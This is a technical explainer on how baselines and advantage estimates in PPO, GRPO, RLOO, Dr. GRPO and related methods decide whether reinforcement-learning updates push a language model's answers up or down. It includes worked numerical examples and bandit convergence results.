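Suppose the prediction rises by 0.01 per token over 100 tokens, from 0 before the first to 0.99 before the last. At λ = 0.95, the first token gets an advantage of about +0.20 if the answer is right and about +0.19 if it is wrong. The outcome has little effect because its weight is only 0.95⁹⁹, or about 0.6%.

Yuan and colleagues found that earlier tokens had more positive advantages, and they argue that this favoured early tokens over late ones and so shortened the responses. To correct this, they trained the critic on responses from a fixed policy before PPO began, and used λ = 1 for the critic's training targets while keeping a lower λ for the actor. The score on the AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 5.6 with ordinary PPO to 49.0 with these changes.

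### A KL charge inside the reward

The reward that enters the TD error isn't always the grader's reward. Developers often want the trained model to stay close to the one it started from, so they keep a frozen copy, the reference model, and charge the policy for drifting away from it. The charge uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π / π_ref) over the policy's choices, where π_ref is the reference model's probability. A program can therefore charge each sampled token its own share:

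r_t − β log(π(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t)).

The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty. The penalty lowers the reward for a token when the policy gives it a higher probability than the reference model does, and slightly raises the reward when the policy gives it a lower probability.

Suppose the policy gives token 2 of the example a probability of 0.74 and the reference model gives it 0.10. The logarithm of the ratio is about 2, so with β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.2. The TD error of token 2 falls from −0.5 to −0.7, and its advantage at λ = 0.95 falls from +0.165 to −0.035. The update now makes the token less likely, although the grader's reward is still 1. Token 1's advantage also falls, from +0.457 to about +0.27, because GAE passes part of the penalty back to it.

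These figures assume that the critic's predictions stay the same. Over time, the critic learns to predict the penalties too, and then a token loses advantage only if its penalty is larger than usual at that point.

Small per-token KL penalties can add up over a long response. With 500 tokens and an average penalty of 0.003, the total is 1.5, so a response with a reward of 1 has a return of −0.5. The penalty is zero at the start of training, when the policy and the reference model are the same. Some developers leave it out. Wang, Li and colleagues, for example, set its coefficient to 0.

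### Subtracting the batch mean

Many implementations also normalize the advantages by subtracting the batch mean from each one and dividing the result by the batch standard deviation. *PPO Deep Dive*, an online lesson, lists this normalization among the engineering details it describes as decisive for language-model training.

If three tokens have advantages of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, their mean is 0.3, and subtracting it gives −0.2, −0.1 and +0.3. The update then pushes down the probabilities of the first two tokens, even though all three did better than the critic predicted. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.22, makes the values larger in magnitude but doesn't change their signs.

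If the three-token response were the whole batch, subtracting the mean advantage would also undo the effect of a high λ. At λ = 0.95, the advantages are +0.457, +0.165 and +0.7, with a mean of 0.441. Subtracting that mean changes token 2's advantage from +0.165 to −0.276.

Normalization can correct for a critic that is wrong by the same amount everywhere. With the lagging critic at 0.4, the advantages of A, B and C are +0.6, +0.1 and −0.4. In a batch that matches the policy's probabilities, their mean is 0.35, and subtracting it gives the correct values of +0.25, −0.25 and −0.75.

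Real batches mix many questions, though, so a critic error on one question can change the advantages on another. Suppose half the batch comes from the three-answer question, with an accurate critic, and the other half from a question on which the critic's predictions are 0.7 too low. The mean advantage is again 0.35, and subtracting it changes the advantage of A, the best possible answer, from +0.25 to −0.10. In a large batch the mean hardly depends on any single token, so subtracting it works much like subtracting a permitted baseline and has little effect on the direction of the average update.

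### Clipping

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed PPO to take several gradient steps on each batch. The advantages stay fixed during these steps while the policy changes, and the algorithm keeps track of the change with the ratio

ρ = π(a | s) / π_old(a | s),

which compares a token's current probability with its probability at the time of sampling. It then maximises the average over all tokens of

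min(ρ Adv, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Adv).

The clip function leaves ρ unchanged inside the interval and otherwise replaces it with the nearer endpoint. With ε = 0.2, a common choice, the interval runs from 0.8 to 1.2. Where the objective uses ρ Adv, the token's coefficient is c = ρ Adv, because the gradient of ρ is ρ times the gradient of the log-probability. Where the objective uses an endpoint in place of ρ, the expression is constant, so the coefficient is zero.

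| Advantage | Ratio ρ | Term in the objective | Push on the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Below 0.8 | ρ Adv | Up |
| Positive | 0.8 to 1.2 | ρ Adv | Up |
| Positive | Above 1.2 | 1.2 Adv | None |
| Negative | Below 0.8 | 0.8 Adv | None |
| Negative | 0.8 to 1.2 | ρ Adv | Down |
| Negative | Above 1.2 | ρ Adv | Down |

A positive advantage therefore produces no gradient once the token's probability is more than 20% above its value at sampling. If B had a probability of 0.30 at sampling, its own term would produce no gradient above 0.36 with a positive advantage, or below 0.24 with a negative one.

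Updates from other tokens can also move the ratio the wrong way. If they reduce B's probability to 0.20 despite its positive advantage, the ratio is 0.67. The minimum then selects the unclipped term, so the gradient still acts to raise B's probability. Clipping removes a token's gradient only when its probability has already moved far enough in the intended direction.

Clipping never reverses the sign of a token's coefficient. It also doesn't fix the token's probability in place, since updates from other tokens can move it further past the limit. At the first gradient step on a fresh batch, every ratio is 1 and nothing is clipped, so clipping never occurs in a strictly on-policy run with one step per batch.

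The limits are relative to a token's starting probability, so they affect rare and common tokens differently. A token that starts at 0.01 reaches the upper limit at 0.012, while a token that starts above about 0.83 can never reach it, because the limit would be a probability above 1. Some researchers have proposed that this asymmetry is why random rewards can improve a model.

Schulman and colleagues (2017) compared clipping with alternatives on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with ε = 0.2. Without clipping or a penalty, the average was −0.39, mainly because of a very poor result on one task. A KL penalty reached 0.74 at best. This penalty is a separate term in the objective that measures how far the policy has drifted from the one that produced the batch, so it doesn't change the rewards or the advantages.

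### What a training log has to record

A log that shows a response and its reward doesn't reveal which way PPO pushed any particular token. Average reward and explained variance don't help, since they describe whole batches. To work out the sign for one token, a reader needs the following:

| Entry | Why the sign depends on it |
|---|---|
| The grader's reward and each token's KL charge | Together they give the reward that enters the TD errors |
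| The critic's predictions when PPO computed the advantages, with γ and λ | They turn the rewards into advantages |
| The mean and standard deviation used for normalization | Subtracting the mean can reverse the sign |
| The token's log-probability at sampling and before each gradient step, with ε | They show whether clipping removed the push |
| The mask that marks which tokens count | A masked token has no push of its own |

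The critic's predictions have to come from the time of the update, because a later version of the critic might give the advantage the opposite sign. The mask is also worth recording, because Lambert lists wrong masking among the silent implementation mistakes that are hardest to find.

With these entries, a reader can reconstruct the coefficient c for every token at every step. Other terms in the objective, such as a separate KL penalty or an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading probability over more tokens, may also push the token's probability up or down. The log must also include the token's log-probability after each step, because the token's own push can be outweighed by updates from other tokens and by momentum that an optimizer such as Adam carries over from earlier steps.

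## GRPO and the group average

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, samples a group of answers to the same question from the policy and uses their average reward as the baseline, so it has no critic. Whether an update makes B more or less likely therefore depends on which other answers are in its group.

### The algorithm step by step

*DeepSeekMath* presents GRPO as a cheaper version of PPO. A critic is hard to train when the reward model scores only the last token, so GRPO replaces it with extra samples. One round of training goes as follows:

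1. Take a batch of questions and keep a frozen copy of the current policy.
2. Draw G responses to each question from the frozen copy. These responses form a group.
3. Score every response with the reward model.
4. Subtract the group's mean reward from each reward, and divide the result by the group's standard deviation.
5. Use this number as the advantage of every token in the response.
6. Update the policy one or more times with PPO's clipped objective, then start again with new questions.

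The advantage of response i, with reward r_i, is therefore

Adv_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r).

The objective first averages over the tokens of each response and then over the responses, so each token in a long response carries less weight than each token in a short one.

GRPO also moves the KL penalty from the reward to a separate term in the objective, which adds β(π_ref/π − 1) to a token's coefficient. This amount is negative when the policy gives the token a higher probability than the reference model does, but it never falls below −β. *DeepSeekMath* used β = 0.04 and 64 responses per question. With rewards of only 0 and 1, the smallest positive advantage in a group of 64 would be about 0.13, too large for this penalty to reverse. Many later versions drop the penalty, as *AgentMath* (2025) did to encourage exploration.

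The original experiments made only one update per batch, so clipping had no effect. Training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of easier word problems.

*DeepSeekMath* also tests a version that scores every reasoning step. This version standardizes all the step scores in a group together, and a token's advantage is the sum of the standardized scores from its own step onward. If a response has three steps with standardized scores of +0.5, −1.0 and +0.8, the tokens in those steps have advantages of +0.3, −0.2 and +0.8. The update makes the middle step less likely and the other two more likely.

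### B in three groups

Answers A, B and C still earn 1, 0.5 and 0. The next table shows B's advantage in three groups of four.

| Group | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of B | Advantages of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, C | 0.625 | 0.415 | −0.30 | A: +0.90, C: −1.51 |
| B, C, C, C | 0.125 | 0.217 | +1.73 | C: −0.58 |
| B, B, B, B | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | none |

In the first group, B is 0.125 below the mean, and dividing by 0.415 gives −0.30. In the second, B is the only answer that earns any credit, and its advantage is nearly twice that of the fully correct answers in the first group because the rewards in the second group vary so little. In the third group, the formula gives 0/0. Implementations avoid this by adding a small constant to the standard deviation, as *AgentMath* does, and the advantage is then 0.

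All three groups can come from the same policy. If the policy chooses A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a given draw of B in a group of four has a negative advantage 81% of the time, a zero advantage 13.5% of the time and a positive one 5.5% of the time. At the early probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the advantage is negative 5.5% of the time and positive 81% of the time, and the chance of zero is unchanged. The group mean is a noisy estimate of the policy's mean reward, so in a small group the advantage sometimes has the wrong sign. Unlike a lagging critic's error, this sampling error is drawn anew with each group.

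### The exact condition for a sign reversal

Dividing by a positive number doesn't change a sign, so a response with a positive reward has a negative advantage exactly when

0 < r_i < mean(r).

Equivalently, its reward is positive but below the average reward of the *other* responses in the group. For B in a group of four, the other three rewards must add up to more than 1.5. A response has a negative reward and a positive advantage when mean(r) < r_i < 0.

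A response's reward can be below the group mean only if another response in the group has a higher reward. The highest-reward response therefore never has a negative advantage and, by the same reasoning, the lowest-reward response never has a positive one.

With rewards of only 0 and 1, every correct answer is a best response. It can lose its push, if all the other answers are correct too, but its own advantage cannot push it down. A reversal needs two different positive rewards in the same group. If failures earn 0, as they usually do, the grader must have at least three levels, such as 0, 0.5 and 1. (A grader that gave 0.5 to wrong answers and 1 to right ones would produce reversals with two levels, but the answers it pushed down would be the wrong ones.)

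The condition covers only a response's own coefficient, and updates from other responses can still make a correct answer less likely.

### Right-or-wrong rewards

When all rewards are 0 or 1, the advantages depend only on p, the share of correct responses in the group. The mean is p and the variance is p(1 − p), so a correct response has the advantage

(1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p)/p),

and a wrong one has −√(p/(1 − p)). Li, Lan and Qi (2026), in *When Right Meets Wrong*, give both formulas. For a group of eight they yield the following values:

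| Correct responses | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

Some papers give slightly different numbers. *NGRPO* (Nan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), for example, gives a single success out of eight an advantage of +2.47 because it divides by the sample standard deviation, which uses G − 1 instead of G. This choice changes the size of the advantages but not their signs.

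A correct answer always earns a reward of 1, but its advantage shrinks from 2.65 to 0 as the policy gets better at the question. Li and colleagues also show that the upward and downward pushes in a group balance. If a share p of the responses are correct, p times their advantage is √(p(1 − p)), the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The wrong responses contribute the same amount with the opposite sign. Bay and Yearick's central point in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) is that, for right-or-wrong rewards, this standard deviation is the size of the training update. It is largest when half the answers are correct.

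This result qualifies a common criticism of GRPO. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a "difficulty bias", in which dividing by a small standard deviation gives the most weight to questions that the policy almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. In a group split 7–1, the odd one out does get an advantage of magnitude 2.65, compared with 1 for each response in an even split. But the other seven get only 0.38, so the average magnitude is 0.66 in the 7–1 group and 1 in the even one. Without the division, the averages would be 0.22 and 0.5. The division gives lopsided groups more weight than they would otherwise have, but still less than evenly split ones.

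### Groups with equal rewards

If every response in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the group contributes nothing to the reward-based part of the update. This happens when the policy solves a question in every response or in none.

Such groups can make up a large part of training. In *Don't Waste Mistakes*, Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with 16 responses per question. Early in training, nearly 45% of the groups contained no correct response, and about 35% still contained none at the end.

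A popular variant called DAPO discards these groups. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which used DAPO for training, states the rule as a requirement that each group contain at least one correct and one incorrect response. Discarding groups doesn't change the sign or size of the advantages in the remaining groups, but the update no longer averages over groups that contribute nothing.

Other researchers want all-wrong groups to contribute to training, and their remedies change which answers the update reinforces. Nan and colleagues add an imaginary response with the highest possible reward to each group before computing the mean and standard deviation. In an all-wrong group of eight, every real response then has an advantage of about −0.35. With partial credit, the same method changes B's advantage in the group B, B, B, B from 0 to −0.5, because the mean rises to 0.6.

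They report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 10.9% of AIME 2025 problems in one attempt after their training, compared with 10.0% after GRPO. With 256 attempts per problem, the figures were 60.0% and 53.3%, but that is a difference of two problems on a 30-problem test.

Feng and colleagues instead lower the reward of a wrong answer according to how confident the policy was in it. Wrong answers to the same question then have different rewards, which GRPO standardizes as usual. Those with the lowest confidence end up above the group mean and get a positive advantage, although the checker gave them 0. The aim is to move the policy away from the wrong answers it is most confident in and towards answers it has rarely produced. The method beat GRPO on MATH with both models they tested, and the gains were mostly on the harder problems.

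A third approach gives the policy hints so that more of its attempts succeed. Kim and Barke (2026), in *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*, show that training with hints can reinforce equally rewarded answers by different amounts. In their example, two correct answers each earn a reward of 1. The policy samples them with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.04 without hints, and 0.10 and 0.02 with hints. If the update doesn't correct for this, on average it reinforces the first answer ten times as much as it normally would and the second half as much, as if their rewards were 10 and 0.5.

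Kim and Barke also simulated guidance that favoured answers worth 0.5 over answers worth 1. Without a correction, training settled on the answers worth 0.5, while training on the true gradient went on to find the better ones.

### Correct answers with negative advantages

Graders often combine correctness with other qualities, such as brevity, into one reward. This reward can take many values even if correctness has only two, so a correct answer can fall below the group mean. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) proved this in *GDEPO* for automated theorem proving, where a program called Lean checks whether each proof is valid.

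In their proof, the total reward of a response is α plus an auxiliary score if the response is correct, and the auxiliary score alone if it is wrong. The auxiliary score lies between 0 and 1, and α is the weight on correctness. Write p for the share of correct responses, a₁ for their average auxiliary score and a₀ for the average auxiliary score of the wrong ones. The correct responses then have an average total of α + a₁, and the mean of the whole group is

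p(α + a₁) + (1 − p)a₀.

If the correct responses have a lower average reward than the whole group, at least one of them must be below the group mean and have a negative advantage. Their average is lower when α + a₁ < a₀, meaning that the average auxiliary score of the wrong responses exceeds that of the correct ones by more than α, the reward for correctness.

Yan and colleagues also claim the converse, that a correct answer can have a negative advantage *only* in this case. That half of the proof fails. Suppose α = 1 and a group has three correct answers with auxiliary scores of 1, 1 and 0, and a wrong one with a score of 0.5. The totals are 2, 2, 1 and 0.5, with a mean of 1.375. The correct answers average 1.67, but the third is still below the group mean because the other two raise it.

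Reversals are therefore more common than the stated condition suggests, and a larger α, the weight on correctness, cannot rule them out. If every answer in a group is correct, α adds the same amount to each reward and cancels when GRPO subtracts the group average. GRPO then pushes down the correct answers with below-average auxiliary scores. A designer who wants shorter proofs may intend this, but it becomes a problem when the policy rarely succeeds and GRPO pushes down one of the few correct answers.

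The remedy in *GDEPO* takes the sign of the advantage from Lean and only the size from the auxiliary scores. It first rescales these scores to run from 0 to 1 within the group. A correct response with a rescaled score of x gets an advantage of x, and a wrong one gets −(1 − x). Correct proofs can then no longer have negative advantages, although one with the lowest score in its group gets 0. The rule applies only to questions where the share of correct responses is at or below a threshold. Above the threshold, the advantages depend on the auxiliary scores alone, and correct proofs can again get negative advantages.

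Yan and colleagues tested this on Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, a model that writes Lean proofs, with rewards for correctness, short length and little repetition. The results are averages over ten runs:

| Training | Pass rate on MiniF2F | Problems solved on PutnamBench | Average tokens on MiniF2F |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, correctness only | 84.8% | 27 | 9,641 |
| GRPO, composite reward | 83.2% | 24 | 7,903 |
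| Composite reward, sign from Lean | 85.3% | 31 | 9,008 |

With ordinary GRPO, the composite reward shortened the proofs but lowered the success rate. This fits the theory, but the comparison can't separate the effect of sign reversals from the effect of rewarding shorter proofs. The model in the last row also isn't directly comparable to the other two, because 30% of its training problems were hard, against 20% of theirs.

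### RLOO, Dr. GRPO and batch-wide normalization

Several close relatives of GRPO change the baseline or the scaling. Most of them leave the sign of each sampled advantage alone.

RLOO, or REINFORCE leave-one-out, compares each response with the average of the others. *Back to Basics* (2024), which applied RLOO to language models, describes that average as a value function without parameters, estimated afresh at every training step. Leaving a response out of its own baseline meets Williams's condition that the baseline not depend on the action just drawn, and Lambert notes that this keeps the gradient estimate exactly unbiased. GRPO's group mean includes the response's own reward, so it breaks the condition. The breach turns out to be harmless, because

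r_i − (mean of the others) = G/(G − 1) × (r_i − group mean).

*The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) describes the same identity as a convenient way to program RLOO. In the group A, A, B, C, the reward of B is 0.167 below the average of the others and 0.125 below the group mean. The two differences always have the same sign. Subtracting the group mean only makes the expected update smaller, by a quarter in groups of four.

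In practice, GRPO and RLOO differ in where they apply the KL penalty. Lambert describes RLOO as summing the penalty over the whole response and subtracting it from the reward. Two correct responses with penalties of 0.1 and 0.3 then have rewards of 0.9 and 0.7. If they form a group of two, RLOO gives them advantages of +0.2 and −0.2, so training makes the second response less likely even though it is correct.

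*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right". The method keeps the group mean but doesn't divide by the response length or the standard deviation. According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, it also removes the KL term.

Dividing by length spreads a response's advantage over all its tokens. If a wrong response has an advantage of −1, each token gets −0.01 when the response has 100 tokens, but only −0.001 when it has 1,000, so training discourages each token less in a long wrong response than in a short one. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that this may partly explain why the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero gave longer responses as it trained. Many people had taken the longer responses as a sign of better reasoning. Many open-source implementations of PPO have the same bias, including some older than GRPO. Dr. GRPO divides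 by a constant instead of the response's length.

Not dividing by the standard deviation also leaves the sign of every sampled advantage unchanged, but it can change the average direction of training. Suppose B earns 0.9 instead of 0.5, and the policy chooses A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The mean reward is 0.87, so B is slightly better than average. In a group of two answers with different rewards, dividing by the standard deviation always gives advantages of +1 and −1. B gets −1 when the other answer is A and +1 when it is C, so its average advantage is −0.6 + 0.1 = −0.5. Without the division, B gets −0.05 against A and +0.45 against C, so its average advantage is 0.6 × (−0.05) + 0.1 × 0.45 = +0.015.

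GRPO with groups of two would therefore suppress an answer that the true gradient reinforces, because its update depends on how often B gets the higher reward, regardless of the margin. The distortion is less extreme in a larger group, where the standard deviation depends less on any one pair of rewards.

Evidence on whether dividing by the standard deviation helps or hurts performance is limited. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that it generally made the final results worse for models trained on Countdown, a rather narrow task of combining numbers to reach a target.

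*REINFORCE++* (2025) standardizes advantages over the whole training batch instead of within each group. As with batch normalization in PPO, the bias from including a response in its own baseline almost disappears when the batch is large. The paper also describes a version with an additional baseline. This version is equivalent to PPO with λ = 1, γ = 1 and two steps of batch normalization in place of the critic.

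If the batch mean is the only baseline, the sign of an advantage can depend on answers to other questions. For example, a batch made up of the groups B, C, C, C and A, A, A, A has a mean reward of 0.5625. B then has a negative advantage, although it is the best answer to its question, and each A has a positive one. GRPO would give B an advantage of +1.73 and each A an advantage of 0. Batch-wide normalization therefore provides a training signal from groups whose answers all get the same reward, but it compares answers to easy questions with answers to hard ones. In a large batch, this mostly adds noise.

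With 0/1 rewards, a correct answer is safe from a negative advantage under all of these baselines, since no average of zeros and ones exceeds 1. A baseline that adds something to the average can exceed it. Li and colleagues propose such a baseline to reduce noise. They drop the standard deviation and add a term that grows when the policy has raised the log-probabilities of correct answers more than those of wrong ones, relative to the reference model. Write D for the difference between these two average changes. The advantage of a correct response works out as

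(1 − p)(1 − 2pD),

which is negative when D is greater than 1/(2p). They measured an average D of 0.27 late in training for Qwen3-4B and 0.56 for Phi-4-mini. At 0.56, a correct response would have a negative advantage once more than about 89% of its group was correct.

### Rewards that depend on the group

So far, the grader has scored each response independently. Some newer schemes also reward a response for differing from the rest of its group, so that the policy doesn't end up repeating one answer. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that here the group mean changes the expected update itself.

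The earlier proof that subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average gradient holds only if the baseline doesn't depend on the sampled response. With a diversity bonus, a response that differs from the others in its group raises their rewards. This raises the group average, which GRPO subtracts from that response's own reward as the baseline.

For a group of K responses, let own(y) be the reward that response y can expect for itself, and ext(y) the total reward that the other K − 1 responses can expect when y is in the group. Each method follows, apart from a scale factor, a policy gradient in which the reward of y is

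own(y) + α ext(y).

Here α depends on the method. Maximizing the group's average reward requires α = 1. Plain REINFORCE has α = 0. RLOO and GRPO without the standard deviation have α = −1/(K − 1), so they penalize a response for benefiting the others. With ordinary rewards, ext(y) is the same for every response, so α makes no difference.

The effect is clearest in groups of two. Suppose two responses each have a quality of 0.8, and the scheme triples their rewards if they differ. Two different responses earn 2.4 each, and two identical ones earn 0.8 each. In both cases the two rewards are equal, so GRPO gives every response an advantage of zero and the bonus has no influence on training. In larger groups, a bonus based on comparing pairs keeps (K − 2)/(2(K − 1)) of its proper weight, which is a third for K = 4, three sevenths for K = 8, and always less than a half.

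Gao and colleagues calculated where training should end up for four answers with basic rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0 plus a diversity bonus. With a bonus weight of 1, the policy that maximizes the group's reward gives them probabilities of about 0.54, 0.29, 0.14 and 0.04. According to their formula, GRPO gives the best two answers probabilities of 0.875 and 0.125 with groups of four. With groups of two, it puts all the probability on the best answer, so the second-best gets none instead of 0.29.

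They then trained Qwen3.5-9B on questions of this kind. In all 12 runs with an exact prediction, the final probabilities differed from the prediction by at most 0.018 in total. With groups of two, GRPO put all the probability on the best answer whether the bonus weight was 0, 1 or 5.

Their alternative, Team-GRPO, credits each response with what it adds to the whole group's reward, which restores α = 1. They compared the two methods on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions where the distribution of the model's answers should match that of people's answers. With two responses per question, GRPO increased the squared error from 0.20 before training to 0.49, because the model converged on the majority answer. Team-GRPO reduced the error to 0.08.

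The correction makes the updates noisier, with 1.1 to 2.1 times the variance of RLOO in groups of four or more. For simple pairwise bonuses, a designer can get the same average update from GRPO by raising the bonus weight (threefold in groups of four), but no weight is large enough in groups of two. Gao and colleagues accept that a designer may not want to credit a response for its effect on the others at all, but point out that such a designer would want α = 0, which GRPO doesn't provide either.

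### Six methods compared

The table assumes that the grader scores each finished response separately and that the reward includes no KL penalty. "Pushed down" refers to the response's own coefficient, or to a single token's coefficient in PPO.

| Method | What it subtracts | Level of the baseline | Can a positive reward be pushed down? | Can a 0/1 success be pushed down? | If all rewards are equal |
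|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain REINFORCE | Nothing | None | No | No | Pushes every draw up if the reward is positive, and does nothing if it is 0 |
| REINFORCE with a mean baseline | An average of past or current rewards | Question or batch | Yes, if below the average | No | No push once the baseline equals the reward |
| PPO | The critic's value estimate | Token | Yes | Yes, for example if the critic predicts more than 1 or λ is below 1 | Depends on the critic's predictions |
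| GRPO | The group mean, then divides by the standard deviation | Group of responses to one question | Yes, if below the group mean | No | No push |
| RLOO | The mean of the other responses | Group, leaving out the response itself | Yes, in the same cases as GRPO | No | No push |
| Dr. GRPO | The group mean, without dividing by the standard deviation | Group of responses to one question | Yes, in the same cases as GRPO | No | No push |

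## Proofs and simulations in small problems

The choice of baseline can affect what the policy finally learns, even though subtracting a permitted baseline leaves the average update unchanged. Researchers have studied this in problems with only a few actions, where they can prove results or repeat a simulation many times. Some algorithms can settle permanently on a worse action under one baseline and reliably find the best action under another. The ordinary policy gradient is less likely to settle permanently on a worse action, but it can stay near one for a very long time.

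### The case for variance reduction

The textbook reason for using a baseline is to reduce variance, which is the average squared distance between the sampled updates and their mean. In the three-answer example, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 and probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the variance of the logit updates (before multiplying by the learning rate) is 0.187 without a baseline and 0.063 with a baseline of 0.75. If the grader adds 10 to every score, the variance without a baseline rises to about 60, while a baseline equal to the mean reward keeps it at 0.063. Noisier updates need a smaller learning rate, which slows training.

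A well-known textbook experiment compared a softmax learner with and without a baseline on randomly generated problems with ten actions each. The true average rewards of the actions were scattered around +4 with a standard deviation of 1, and each individual reward had noise of the same size. The learner trained for 1,000 steps at learning rates of 0.1 and 0.4, and the baseline was the running average of all its past rewards. Without the baseline, it chose the best action much less often at both learning rates.

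The +4 makes the problem hard. The best of ten such actions is worth about 5.5 on average. Without a baseline, a typical action therefore gets a coefficient of about 4 and the best one only slightly more, so nearly every draw makes the drawn action more likely. With the baseline, the coefficients are centred near zero.

Van Roy gives an example with two actions that succeed 96% and 94% of the time, where a success earns 1 and a failure 0. The probability of the better action reliably approached 1 with a running average as the baseline, but moved erratically and didn't reliably approach 1 without a baseline. This is because, when the two actions are equally likely, the expected update raises the better action's logit by only 0.005. Without a baseline, each success moves that logit by 0.5, a hundred times as much, up or down depending on which action succeeded. With a baseline of 0.95, each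 success moves it by only 0.025, although the rare failures still move it by 0.475.

Both experiments fit the view that a baseline only speeds up learning, but they can't rule out that it does more, because a slow run and a permanently stuck one can look the same when the experiment ends.

### Equal variance, different outcomes

To separate the two explanations, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, compared baselines that give exactly the same variance. They started from the baseline that minimises it,

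b* = E[R(a) ‖∇log π(a)‖²] / E[‖∇log π(a)‖²].

This baseline is an average reward that weights each action by its probability times the squared length of its gradient. In the three-answer example, the squared lengths are 0.26 for A, 0.86 for B and 1.26 for C, so the likely answer A counts for less than it does in the ordinary mean. This gives b* ≈ 0.53, compared with a mean of 0.75.

The variance is a quadratic function of the baseline with its minimum at b*. Adding 0.5 to b* therefore increases the variance by exactly as much as subtracting 0.5. In the example, both changes raise it to about 0.171, but the coefficients are very different:

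| Answer | Reward | Coefficient if b ≈ 0.03 | Coefficient if b ≈ 1.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +0.97 | −0.03 |
| B | 0.5 | +0.47 | −0.53 |
| C | 0 | −0.03 | −1.03 |

With the low baseline, drawing B makes B more likely. With the high baseline, drawing any answer makes that answer less likely, though the drop is very small for A.

Chung and colleagues used a three-armed bandit, a problem with one situation and three actions, called arms. The rewards were 1, 0.7 and 0, and the policy began with about 94% of its probability on the worst arm. They ran the ordinary policy gradient 15 times with each baseline. With b* − 0.5, the policies quickly became nearly deterministic, and some spent a long time choosing the 0.7 arm almost every time. With b* + 0.5, all 15 runs found the best arm, and along the way they stayed further from policies that always choose a worse arm.

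A low baseline makes most coefficients positive and produces "committal" behaviour, in which the policy tends to repeat whatever it has just done, good or bad. A high baseline makes most coefficients negative and produces "non-committal" behaviour, in which the policy moves away from recent choices and keeps trying others. At any given policy, the updates have the same average and variance under both baselines, so neither quantity can explain the difference.

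The policy's mean reward also worked well, even though it doesn't minimise the variance. Once a policy favours good actions, their gradients shrink and b* falls below the mean, as in the three-answer example. The mean is then a somewhat high baseline, which Chung and colleagues say helps justify its popularity.

### How a policy can lock onto the worse action

Chung and colleagues used the natural policy gradient to prove that the baseline can change the final result. Its expected update changes each logit by η times the action's advantage. To estimate this update from a single draw, the algorithm changes only the drawn action's logit and divides the coefficient by that action's probability, so drawing a rare action causes a very large change.

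Take two arms with rewards of 1 and 0. Let p be the probability of the better arm, and let θ be its logit minus the worse arm's. With a step size of α and a baseline of b, drawing the better arm changes θ by α(1 − b)/p, and drawing the worse one changes it by αb/(1 − p).

If b = −1, the worse arm's coefficient is 0 − (−1) = +1, so drawing it lowers θ and makes that arm more likely next time. Training without a baseline on rewards of 2 and 1 would be identical. Chung and colleagues ran this set-up 100 times for 200 steps at each of three step sizes. The policy settled on the worse arm in 5% of runs at the smallest step size, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest.

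They also proved that with any fixed negative baseline and any fixed step size, there is a positive chance of drawing the worse arm forever. An endless run of bad luck normally has probability zero, as it would for a coin that never lands heads. Here, though, each draw of the worse arm makes the next one more likely. With a step size of 1 and both arms equally likely at the start, the probability of drawing the worse arm, given that every earlier draw was also the worse arm, is about 0.5, 0.88, 0.96, 0.985 and 0.994 over the first five draws. These probabilities approach 1 so fast that the chance of never drawing the better arm, which is the product of all of them, is about 0.41 instead of zero.

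The average update still points the right way throughout, because θ rises by α at every step when averaged over the two possible draws, whatever the baseline is. But when p has fallen to 0.001, that average combines tiny decreases on almost every draw with an increase of 2,000α once in a thousand draws. If the probability of choosing the worse arm gets close to 1 before that rare draw happens, the draw may never come, and the run may stay stuck even though its average update is correct.

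If b is between 0 and 1, the worse arm gets a negative coefficient and every draw raises θ. With b = 1 − p, every draw raises θ by exactly α, so the update has zero variance. The baseline with the least variance is therefore also safe in this two-armed problem.

Theorem 1 of *Beyond variance reduction* shows that, in a three-armed bandit, the natural policy gradient with the minimum-variance baseline has a positive probability of converging to a suboptimal arm, however small the fixed step size. In the same problem, it converges to the best arm with probability 1 if it uses a particular baseline with higher variance.

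Any baseline between the best and second-best rewards is safe, and Chung and colleagues call it a "gap baseline". For rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, it could be 0.85. Subtracting it from the rewards gives coefficients of +0.15, −0.15 and −0.85. Drawing the best arm raises its logit, while drawing any other arm lowers that arm's logit and leaves the others unchanged, so the best arm becomes more likely after every draw. The minimum-variance baseline can fall below 0.7 when the policy rarely picks the best arm, and then each draw of the second-best arm reinforces that arm.

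Training has to lower the probability of the arm worth 0.7 despite its fairly high reward, and whether it does depends on the sign of the arm's coefficient. A designer who knew where to set a gap baseline would already know a lot about the best action.

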